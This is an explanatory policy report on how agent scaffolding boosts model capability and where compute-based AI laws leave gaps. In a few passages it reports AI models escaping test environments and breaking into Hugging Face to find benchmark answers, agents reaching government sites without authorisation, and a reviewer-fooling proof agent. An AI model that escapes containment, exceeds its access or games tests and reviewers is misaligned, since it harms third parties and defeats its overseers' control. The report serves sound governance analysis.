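Some scaffolding runs many copies of a model together. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which one agent talks to the user and divides a research problem among other agents. Those agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, while reviewer agents send back work that contains errors. All of them use standard Gemini models with no special training. The review sometimes fails because an agent revises a flawed proof until the reviewer can no longer find the flaw.

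*Harness Engineering* (2026) attempts to measure the parts of agent software separately on a set of software repairs. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools added 3.3, and the code connecting them to the model added 2.2. Changing only the model's standing instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points.

### The same weights with different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an AI has to work out by playing. An AI scores well if it finishes them in about as few actions as people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for one model with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, its best score was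 99.9 per cent.

Extra inference doesn't explain the difference. At Astra's maximum reasoning effort, the adapter run scored 98.6 per cent and cost $17,332, while the standard run cost $26,098. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect in July, with tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's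 own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

Whether the adapter adds capability is debatable. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness may have hidden an ability that Astra already had. Either way, a regulator who tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have badly underestimated it. The choice of harness can also exaggerate progress between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the older model had used the Standard harness.

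In other cases, much of the gain comes from extra inference. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built alone to solve an earlier set of visual puzzles. The system collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three companies' models, which work from text, from images or by writing code. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the answers and choose two to submit.

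Land's system scored 72.9 per cent at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2, which supplies 21 of the 29 answers, scored 52.9 per cent alone at $1.90 per puzzle, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent. Land also compares his system with "Gemini 3 Pro", which he calls a standalone model, but his own table shows that its 54.0 per cent score came from another company's scaffolding around Gemini.

Land's data roughly separate the effect of the software from that of inference. On 167 public test items, the system solved 128. Submitting the two most common answers to each item would have solved about 120, so the judges added only about eight. Most of the advantage over a single model therefore seems to come from generating many varied answers, which accounted for 87 per cent of the cost. But Land ran the system only once on each set of puzzles, and he didn't test whether GPT-5.2 alone would have done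 as well with the same budget.

When Epoch AI tested the AI co-mathematician on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, then a record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19 per cent. The agent software's contribution to this gain can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the tests. The base model had a hard limit on tokens, while the co-mathematician had none, could work on a problem for up to 48 hours, and could call Gemini Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning system. Zheng and colleagues credit the co-mathematician's parallel investigations, reviews and tools for the improvement, and acknowledge that it probably cost more to run.

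### Converting the gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same performance without the improvement. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model trained with five times the compute but no browser, the browser's gain is 5. The table gives some of the estimates. Several of these techniques need a little extra training, which changes the weights slightly.

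| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model with a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model with a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS, an agent that explores and tests possible solutions | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
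| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |

In the result most relevant to the law, GPT-3.5 with LATS scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it on a programming test. Common estimates put GPT-3.5's training at about 2 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, and GPT-4's at about ten times that, which is above it.

However, extra inference could account for all of that gain. LATS considers five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option, for up to 80 calls. By Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates, that many calls would be worth about ten times the training compute on most language tasks. The first two rows are better evidence that the software itself adds capability, because those gains came without extra inference. With a calculator, for instance, a model can get arithmetic right without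 being good at it.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test isn't as useful overall as five times the training compute, which improves a model at almost everything. Outsiders can't do the calculation reliably for the 2026 systems because the developers haven't published the training compute of the models involved.

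### Does it help strong models most?

Defenders of thresholds can reply that good scaffolding is of little use to a weak model, so models above the threshold remain the main concern. One reason to expect this is that the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time does so 82 per cent of the time. Davidson and colleagues also found that many improvements work only when a model is large enough.

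Newer evidence is mixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three kinds of scaffolding on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. He had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffolding. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffolding changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, by 28 points, or half that if attempts spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of excluded. On the easier questions, the score of the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed the most, by 23 points. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 6 points at either level, so strength alone doesn't predict the effect. One of the three kinds of scaffolding also had different tools, which makes the results harder to compare.

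Results on coding tests suggest that weaker models gain more from agent software. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent depending on the harness (the agent software around the model), while the newer Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2 and 77.6, though they had less room to improve. But replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same harness raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent, a bigger gain than moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its worst harness to its best.

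In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write scaffolding for weaker ones. The weaker models answered questions about what characters in a story know, believe and want. The best scaffolding raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Gemini-3.5-flash, which was already better at the tests, gained less. Most of the gain came from using ordinary code for reasoning that the models did unreliably, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts mattered less.

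These tests suit scaffolding unusually well, and on one of them the software could work out the answers from fixed rules. Writing such rules for breaking into an unfamiliar computer network would probably be much harder. But the method needs no training, so it raises a problem that distillation doesn't. Somebody could use a strong model through an online service to write the scaffolding, then run it privately with an open-weight model.

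GPT-5.4-mini's training compute isn't public, but other research used models that are almost certainly below every threshold. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that scaffolding improved an 8-billion-parameter model's use of tools. Many of the model's failures were mechanical, such as login or request-format errors, and software could correct them. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model completed a software task with every kind of scaffolding tested, at costs that differed by a factor of 139, though this was only one task. A model of that size would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

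Scaffolding can therefore make models below the thresholds considerably more useful, especially when their mistakes are mechanical. None of these studies shows that small models catch up with the best ones when both have good software. Land also notes that newer models soon narrowed his system's lead at a fraction of the cost. But regulators can't tell from a compute threshold when software has given a smaller model a dangerous skill.

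### Rules for models and rules for systems

Even when a threshold covers the underlying model, the model's developer may have no part in the system that causes harm. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds apply to the trained model, while its developer, the company that offers it to customers and its user are often different. In Land's case, one person combined models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each company could see only the requests to its own model.

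Caparelli Piochi gives the more worrying example of a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. The model alone does poorly on tests for dangerous skills. Once it can run code and search the web, it can look for weak points, try out attacks and read about newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Adding the agent's computation to the model's training compute would hardly change the total. Caparelli Piochi says one task can take hundreds of calls to the model. Even 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each would use 5 million tokens, half as many as Ord's 10-million-token answer. That answer takes about a millionth of the compute used to train the model.

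The EU's one-third rule for modified models doesn't cover agent software either, because it measures additional training, and a company that only writes scaffolding does none. The AI Act's rules for AI systems apply regardless of training compute, but, as with biology tools, the high-risk duties depend mainly on the system's intended purpose. A tool for screening job applicants can be high-risk even if it uses a tiny model. But a general coding agent has no such purpose, and somebody who builds an agent for crime is unlikely to declare that purpose. The rules for systems are therefore better suited to preventing unfair hiring decisions than the large-scale attacks that the systemic-risk tier is meant to prevent.

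If the underlying model is in the systemic-risk tier, its developer can assess the risks properly only by testing the model with scaffolding at least as good as outsiders are likely to build. This is difficult because, in Starace's results, the best scaffolding for one model was not the best for another. If the model is below the tier, neither its developer nor the agent's builder normally has to run such tests.

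California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models internally, so these laws regulate some agents before release. The duty covers, for example, the risks of giving an unreleased model tools and letting it work on the company's own research. It doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, or to a company that builds an agent on someone else's model.

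The EU's position on internal use is less clear. Ord says the AI Act requires oversight only once a developer places a model on the market, but this concerns the rules for models. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the rules for systems also cover those a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. He finds, however, that nobody has worked out in detail what those duties require while the system is running.

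## Does one law catch what another misses?

The EU and the three American states set different thresholds, so the EU covers some models that the states leave out. But all four laws use training compute to decide which models are subject to the strictest duties, so they tend to miss the same risks where compute is a poor guide to danger.

### Six cases under four laws

The table shows how each law applies to six hypothetical cases, assuming that every product is on sale in both Europe and the US, that the New York and Illinois laws are in force, and that the European Commission has not designated any model. A "covered model" here is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations by a developer with over $500 million in revenue.

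| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight reasoning model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Lighter tier only | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Covered model that an outsider lightly fine-tunes | No provider duties for the outsider | No duties for the outsider | No duties for the outsider | No duties for the outsider |
| Specialised biology model, 10^24 FLOP | Probably no duties | No duties | No duties | No duties |
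| Agent that another firm builds on a covered model | Strict tier for the model's developer; rules for AI systems for the agent's builder | Duties for the model's developer only | Duties for the model's developer only | Duties for the model's developer only |
| General-purpose model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Strict tier | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| General-purpose model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from a firm with $50 million in revenue | Strict tier | Release and incident reports | Release and incident reports | Release and incident reports |

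The open-weight reasoning model is about the size of DeepSeek-V3. The EU's lighter tier at least puts the model's developer in contact with a regulator. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. But those letters were about transparency and copyright, not what the models could do.

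California also invites developers to report safety incidents involving foundation models below its threshold, but doesn't require them to. New York left this invitation out, according to Gluck's chart *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

The EU divides supervision of the agent and its underlying model between authorities. Mondaq explains that the AI Office supervises the model and any system that the model's developer builds on it. National authorities supervise most systems that other firms build, so no single regulator is responsible for both the model and the agent. The agent's builder can complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's developer has broken the rules, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But the agent can be dangerous even if the model's developer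 has followed every rule.

SB 53 places some duties on the firm with $50 million in revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes the law as covering only models from developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but Gluck notes that this threshold applies only to the heavier duties, such as the safety framework. However, California, like New York and Illinois, can penalise only large frontier developers for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident, so the firm would not face those penalties.

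### Gaps in the number and gaps in the measure

If all four legislatures lowered their thresholds to 10^24, their laws would all cover the general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. The states miss it today only because their thresholds are too high to include it.

In Epoch AI's data as of May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models with estimated training compute between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch's list from mid-2025 had 23. The two counts differ on some models, including GPT-4.5, which is above 10^26 in the CSIS count and below it in the older list.

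When two laws differ only in their compute thresholds, the stricter one can partly make up for the other. A developer that sells its model in Europe has to test it for systemic risks, and any safeguards it adds may protect Californians too. Speakers at a September 2026 conference expected companies to follow the strictest standard everywhere because training a separate version for each jurisdiction would cost too much, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. The European law doesn't help Californians if the developer stays out of Europe.

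The lower threshold would also catch the open-weight reasoning model, but more efficient training could soon put an equally capable model below 10^24 too.

No threshold would solve the remaining problems, because light fine-tuning takes almost no training compute, agent software takes none, and a specialised biology model isn't general-purpose. Even if legislators dropped the generality requirement, New York's law would still miss many biology models. As Gluck notes, the law exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. Universities built most of the biology models in Epoch's database.

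Inference compute is another shared gap. Ansari found that the AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice impose no duties based on it. The state laws' definitions of a frontier model count only training compute.

### Why it matters that the gaps coincide

A simple illustration with invented figures shows the difference between separate and shared gaps. Suppose each of four laws misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, the share that escapes all four is:

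0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent

Suppose each of four laws misses 200 out of 1,000 dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only one or two models would escape all four laws, but if the laws miss models for the same reason, the same 200 would escape every law and three of the laws would add nothing.

Having several laws helps less than one might expect if their misses are only partly independent. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 models escape all four laws for a shared reason, and that each law also misses 50 of the others at random. Each law still misses 20 per cent. Hardly any of the other 850 models would escape all four laws, but the 150 would. They would also escape a fifth state's law if it copied the same definition.

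The real thresholds are not independent, because any general-purpose model above the states' 10^26 threshold is also above the EU's 10^25, apart from small differences in what each law counts. If a developer sells such a model in Europe, the EU already covers it, so the three state laws extend coverage only to models that developers keep out of the European market. The state laws also add some duties, such as the yearly audit in Illinois, but the audit applies only to large developers whose models are already above the threshold.

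CSIS attributes the similarity between these laws to the people and companies involved in writing them. The state bills took their threshold from Biden's order, which the EU's negotiators also used as a benchmark. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, is vice-chair of another working group on the code and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Mostly the same companies lobbied on all the laws.

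Because the laws are similar, a company can use much of the same paperwork in several places. But if the people drafting them made a mistake about what can be inferred from training compute, they probably repeated it in each law.

### The EU's power to designate smaller models

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the power to designate models below 10^25 complements the threshold by covering models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

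The Commission can use the power on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strict tier. An alert must give the facts and reasons. Under the European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel's members. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

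A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the European Commission to reassess it after six months at the earliest. The developer must give reasons that have arisen since the decision, according to the Commission.

The Commission can use this power only if a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so being dangerous is not enough by itself. DeepSeek-R1 would have been a strong candidate in January 2025, because it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A model that is mediocre at most things but very good at planning cyberattacks would be a harder case. The Commission might have to rely on the model's impact, which could include how many people use it.

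The first three criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. A small model scores low on most of these almost by definition, but the Commission has to consider the criteria together and can amend them through a delegated act. It can also draw on external studies, published by its Joint Research Centre in October 2025, on how to identify high-impact capabilities and on using a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

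Designation clearly helps with only one of the cases that all four laws miss, the open-weight reasoning model. The Commission can't designate a biology model that isn't general-purpose. An agent is a system built around a model, so the Commission could designate the model but not the agent. Before designating the fine-tuned copy, it would have to decide that the changes had created a new model with its own provider.

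Even for the open-weight model, designation could come too late. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission before training, so officials might not hear of the model until anyone can download it. They could then require the developer to test it and reduce its risks, but they couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

### Has the Commission designated anything?

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of the European Commission designating a model below the threshold. The Commission's most recent account of the scientific panel's work, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November), mentions neither a designation nor an alert. This doesn't rule out either, since an alert could be confidential and a short news item may leave things out.

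The Commission has also had little time. It appointed the panel in June 2026 and gained its enforcement powers in August. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them to developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The panel later contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. The known enforcement work on safety has therefore focused on developers that the threshold already covers.

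Limited staffing may keep it that way. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

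Designating a small model also takes more work than applying the threshold, because the Commission has to find the model and build the case itself.

### What the states can change

No state regulator has a comparable power. California's legislature considered a weaker version while drafting SB 53. The text that CSIS quotes would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature after finding that smaller developers, or those well behind the most advanced, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report would have proposed a way to deal with the risk, but extending the law to those developers would have required new legislation.

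Gluck adds that earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the law's definitions directly, but the final version leaves this to the legislature.

New York's regulator can make rules, such as one requiring more information after an incident, but neither it nor Illinois's regulator can change the threshold.

A state legislature could respond quickly to a serious incident by adopting a different compute threshold or a different test. Until one does, a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations remains outside all three laws, even if state officials know about it.

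### Can liability law fill the gaps?

General liability law is a better candidate for an independent check because it doesn't depend on training compute. If a company sells a fine-tuned model or an agent that causes injury, a court can consider whether the company was careless or its product defective, regardless of whether the underlying model took 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train.

Its main weakness is that it applies after the harm is done, although the prospect of a lawsuit can make companies more careful. It also works best against a defendant with enough money to pay. The state laws define a catastrophe to include property damage of more than $1 billion, which is over 20 times the yearly revenue of the smaller developer in the table. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model anonymously may never be found.

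Responsibility can also be hard to establish. One company may have trained the model, a second fine-tuned it and a third given it access to a customer's computers. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. Gluck also points out that neither California nor New York created a private right to sue over a breach of its frontier law, and New York explicitly ruled one out. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law.

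Liability is therefore most useful for the agent and the commercially sold fine-tuned model, where there is a company to sue and the harm may be small enough for that company to pay for. It offers much less protection against a biological attack or a criminal with a private copy of a model.

### Which companies' agents got loose in 2026?

The thresholds look better when judged by the best-known incidents of 2026. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. Stan reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an unreleased model, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

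At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of September's news, says that Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures, and that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the US.

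All four companies have revenue well above $500 million and at least one model on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The training compute of most of their models isn't public, but their leading models are very likely to be above the European threshold. It is less certain that each model took more than 10^26 operations. But a company that has trained even one such model is a frontier developer under the state laws, so those laws probably cover all four. This is evidence against the claim that compute thresholds direct regulators to the wrong developers.

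However, a law can cover a developer without imposing a duty that applies to the incident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The question is harder for an unreleased model than for one already on the market. Under the state laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm such as death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer. Changing the compute threshold would not solve either problem.

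The incidents also came from companies that test their models heavily, monitor their agents and face public pressure to disclose failures. If a small company's agent had done the same thing, the company might not have noticed, and the victim might not have known whose model it was. Experts quoted by El Cronista said that independent researchers had discovered some of the breaches, including the one in Australia's public healthcare system, so the record doesn't depend entirely on the companies' honesty. But researchers may also pay more attention to the best-known companies.

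In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the companies were testing models they had trained themselves. Those incidents therefore provide little evidence about an agent that one firm builds on another's model, and none about biology models or fine-tuned copies. They also involved cybersecurity tests, in which developers deliberately have their models practise attacks. According to Hindustan Times, a UN scientific panel that studied the Hugging Face breach wanted governments to look beyond models to the activity of agents more broadly.

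Later incidents may involve much smaller models. At an industry summit in Dublin in October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited an Anthropic report suggesting that small models might be only months away from behaving like computer worms. Such models could copy themselves between devices, with no central switch to turn them off, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. The forecast may be wrong, since models small enough to run on household devices may turn out to be too weak to spread this way. If it is right, the models could be below all four thresholds, and their developers would normally have had no duty to test for the ability to self-copy before release.

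## What could supplement or replace the compute trigger?

Legislators who want to close these gaps can change the training-compute threshold or base duties on something else, such as test results, the number of users, a company's spending or how people run a model. They need to compare any alternative with training compute on how early it gives warning, how easy it is to check and how much it costs small companies.

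### A threshold that follows the largest runs

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, about 15 new models a year would qualify. Erben, Negele and colleagues would instead raise the fixed compute threshold to get a similar result, covering the top 10 to 20 models.

Old models such as GPT-4 would no longer be covered, and regulators could concentrate on the newest ones. Small developers would benefit too, because the threshold would rise as computation became cheaper.

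However, a relative threshold can exempt a capable model because a competitor's training run was bigger. In mid-2025, Grok 4's training run would have set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it might have fallen below the threshold, even though evaluators didn't find Grok 4 much better. A relative threshold also still misses the risks that training compute doesn't measure, and it exempts even more of the efficiently trained models.

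It also makes coverage harder to predict. A developer planning a run would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which most keep secret. A ranking is even harder, because a regulator can't identify the top 20 models without collecting figures from many more than 20 developers. The practical version is probably for the regulator to collect the figures in confidence and publish a fixed threshold once or twice a year. Developers could then plan, though the threshold would always be slightly out of date.

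### Lower thresholds

Ord suggests a second, lower threshold to account for inference. The law would cover any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model above a smaller number, such as 10^24, if its post-training lets it make good use of extra inference compute. He considered counting inference compute toward the threshold, but saw a serious problem in that whether the law covered a model would then depend on how somebody used it, while compute thresholds are supposed to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

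The lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 3.9 × 10^24 operations, and its developer could have known this in advance. A hundredfold margin is also generous for most tasks, though perhaps not for problems whose answers are easy to check.

Ord concedes that his rule would be more complex and less clear-cut. The rule's second condition also excludes fewer models than it once did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that basically every other leading developer copied OpenAI's o1 and began training models to reason at length. If almost every serious model meets the condition, Ord's rule amounts to a threshold of 10^24. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million at Meta's training speed and $2 per chip-hour, so the rule would cover many start-ups and some universities.

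The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes still lower limits, for a different purpose. It wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla lists three limits in the proposal:

- Developers would have to declare any training run above 10^22 operations, get approval for it and accept oversight.
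- The agreement would ban post-training runs above 10^23.
- It would ban all training runs above 10^24.

GPT-3, a model from 2020, would have needed approval under these limits. DeepSeek-V3 would have been illegal, and so would R1's post-training, which took roughly 6.6 × 10^23 operations. The ban would also have stopped the largest versions of Evo 2 and ESM3, unless the agreement exempted specialised models.

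Checking compliance would be very difficult at the lowest limit. At Meta's speed, a single server with eight H100 chips performs 10^22 operations in about five weeks, at a rental cost of around $14,000. Inspectors would have to monitor small computer rooms as well as the large data centres where companies train their best models.

Ruiloba Portilla tests Ord's argument and concludes that these limits remain workable. But he wants them to allow for the capability that extra inference adds, and thinks regulators should consider a model's size as well as its training compute. Algorithmic progress is a bigger threat to a permanent ban. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in two years. The ban would then hold only if governments also slowed algorithmic research, as Barnett proposes, or kept lowering the limits. Even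 the strictest of these limits would not cover agent software or brief fine-tuning runs, which can take less than 10^20 operations.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A more direct approach is to test what models can do and impose duties on those that score high enough. In principle the EU already does this, and the Joint Research Centre's external study looks at how to identify high-impact capabilities. A regulator could, for example, use a capability scale like the one Ho and colleagues built and apply the duties to every model that scores within a set distance of the best. Like the EU's designation power, this could catch a strong all-round model such as DeepSeek-R1 but might miss one with a single alarming skill.

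President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, relies on capability tests and doesn't mention training compute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The state laws use a similar term with a different meaning, and the order could cover a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

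Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process productive.

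Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training a model to hide its skills on them. But if the criteria for review are secret too, a developer can't tell whether its model will need review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that developers should be able to predict this before training ends. She compares the order with American export controls, which for decades set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests. She would also check whether the model changes significantly after training, how the developer releases it and how many people it reaches.

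A cyber test can reveal danger regardless of training compute, so it could catch an efficient small model, a fine-tuned copy or an agent if testers use good scaffolding and enough inference compute. However, the order's benchmark doesn't cover biology, and even for cybersecurity it may be applied to few models. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, people familiar with the plans told Politico that the government would vet only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. If so, the government would not test an efficient open-weight model from China.

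Capability triggers can also miss dangerous models, because someone has to decide which models to test before there are any results. No agency could properly test every modified version of Llama or every biology tool. A compute threshold at least gives officials a shortlist, though it may omit many dangerous models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that researchers still disagree about how to measure some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and about which of them matter. They think the main task of regulation for now is to help governments learn about such properties before they become obvious. A law that applies only after a clear test result takes effect too late to do that. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because a tester can see whether a model broke into a computer.

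### Counting users

Legislators could also base duties on how many people use a model. Annex XIII of the AI Act already lists reach among the factors for designating models below the threshold. It presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The number of users is a reasonable measure of how far an ordinary failure would spread. If a model gives bad medical advice or suddenly stops working, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A trigger based on user numbers can cover an efficient model, a commercial derivative or an agent, however much compute went into it. It also spares start-ups until they become popular. Regulators can audit the account records of a company that runs its own service.

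The number of users is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. It gives no early warning because a model has no users before release. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or thousands of customers. A biology tool may have only a few dozen expert users, but one of them could cause a disaster.

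### Regulating companies by their size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. The law would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passed a certain amount. They point out that American law has long regulated banks and insurers as companies, because their products change too fast for rules about each one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper.

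They argue partly that training compute will become harder to define. If models learn continuously after release, lawmakers must decide whether all the compute used to run them counts as training. A covered model might also produce a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. It isn't obvious whether the successor should also be covered. State legislatures could answer such questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another, even if both laws set the threshold at 10^26.

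They also argue that compute thresholds miss important models from the biggest companies. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1's release, but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company-based rule would cover it because OpenAI made it. Such a rule can also address risks that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or an employee sabotaging internal safety systems.

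The incidents of 2026 strongly support a company-based trigger. It would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and nobody would have needed to know how much compute each escaped model had used. The regulator would also know which companies to watch before they planned their next training run, but it would learn about a particular model only if the company had to report it.

Spending is easier to audit than computing operations in one respect, because companies already keep accounts. But legislators would still have to define what counts. Large technology companies also spend money on advertising systems, cloud services and chips, and a law would have to specify how much of that is AI research.

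The main gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that itleaves out small companies by design. At $2 per chip-hour, training DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million, though the developer's total research budget was certainly larger. A company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model may spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach should not be the only one, and they also exclude specialised systems from it.

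A spending trigger could exclude some models that the state laws now cover. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a company could pay for seven and still spend less than $1 billion. If legislators used $1 billion as the only test, that company would have no duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

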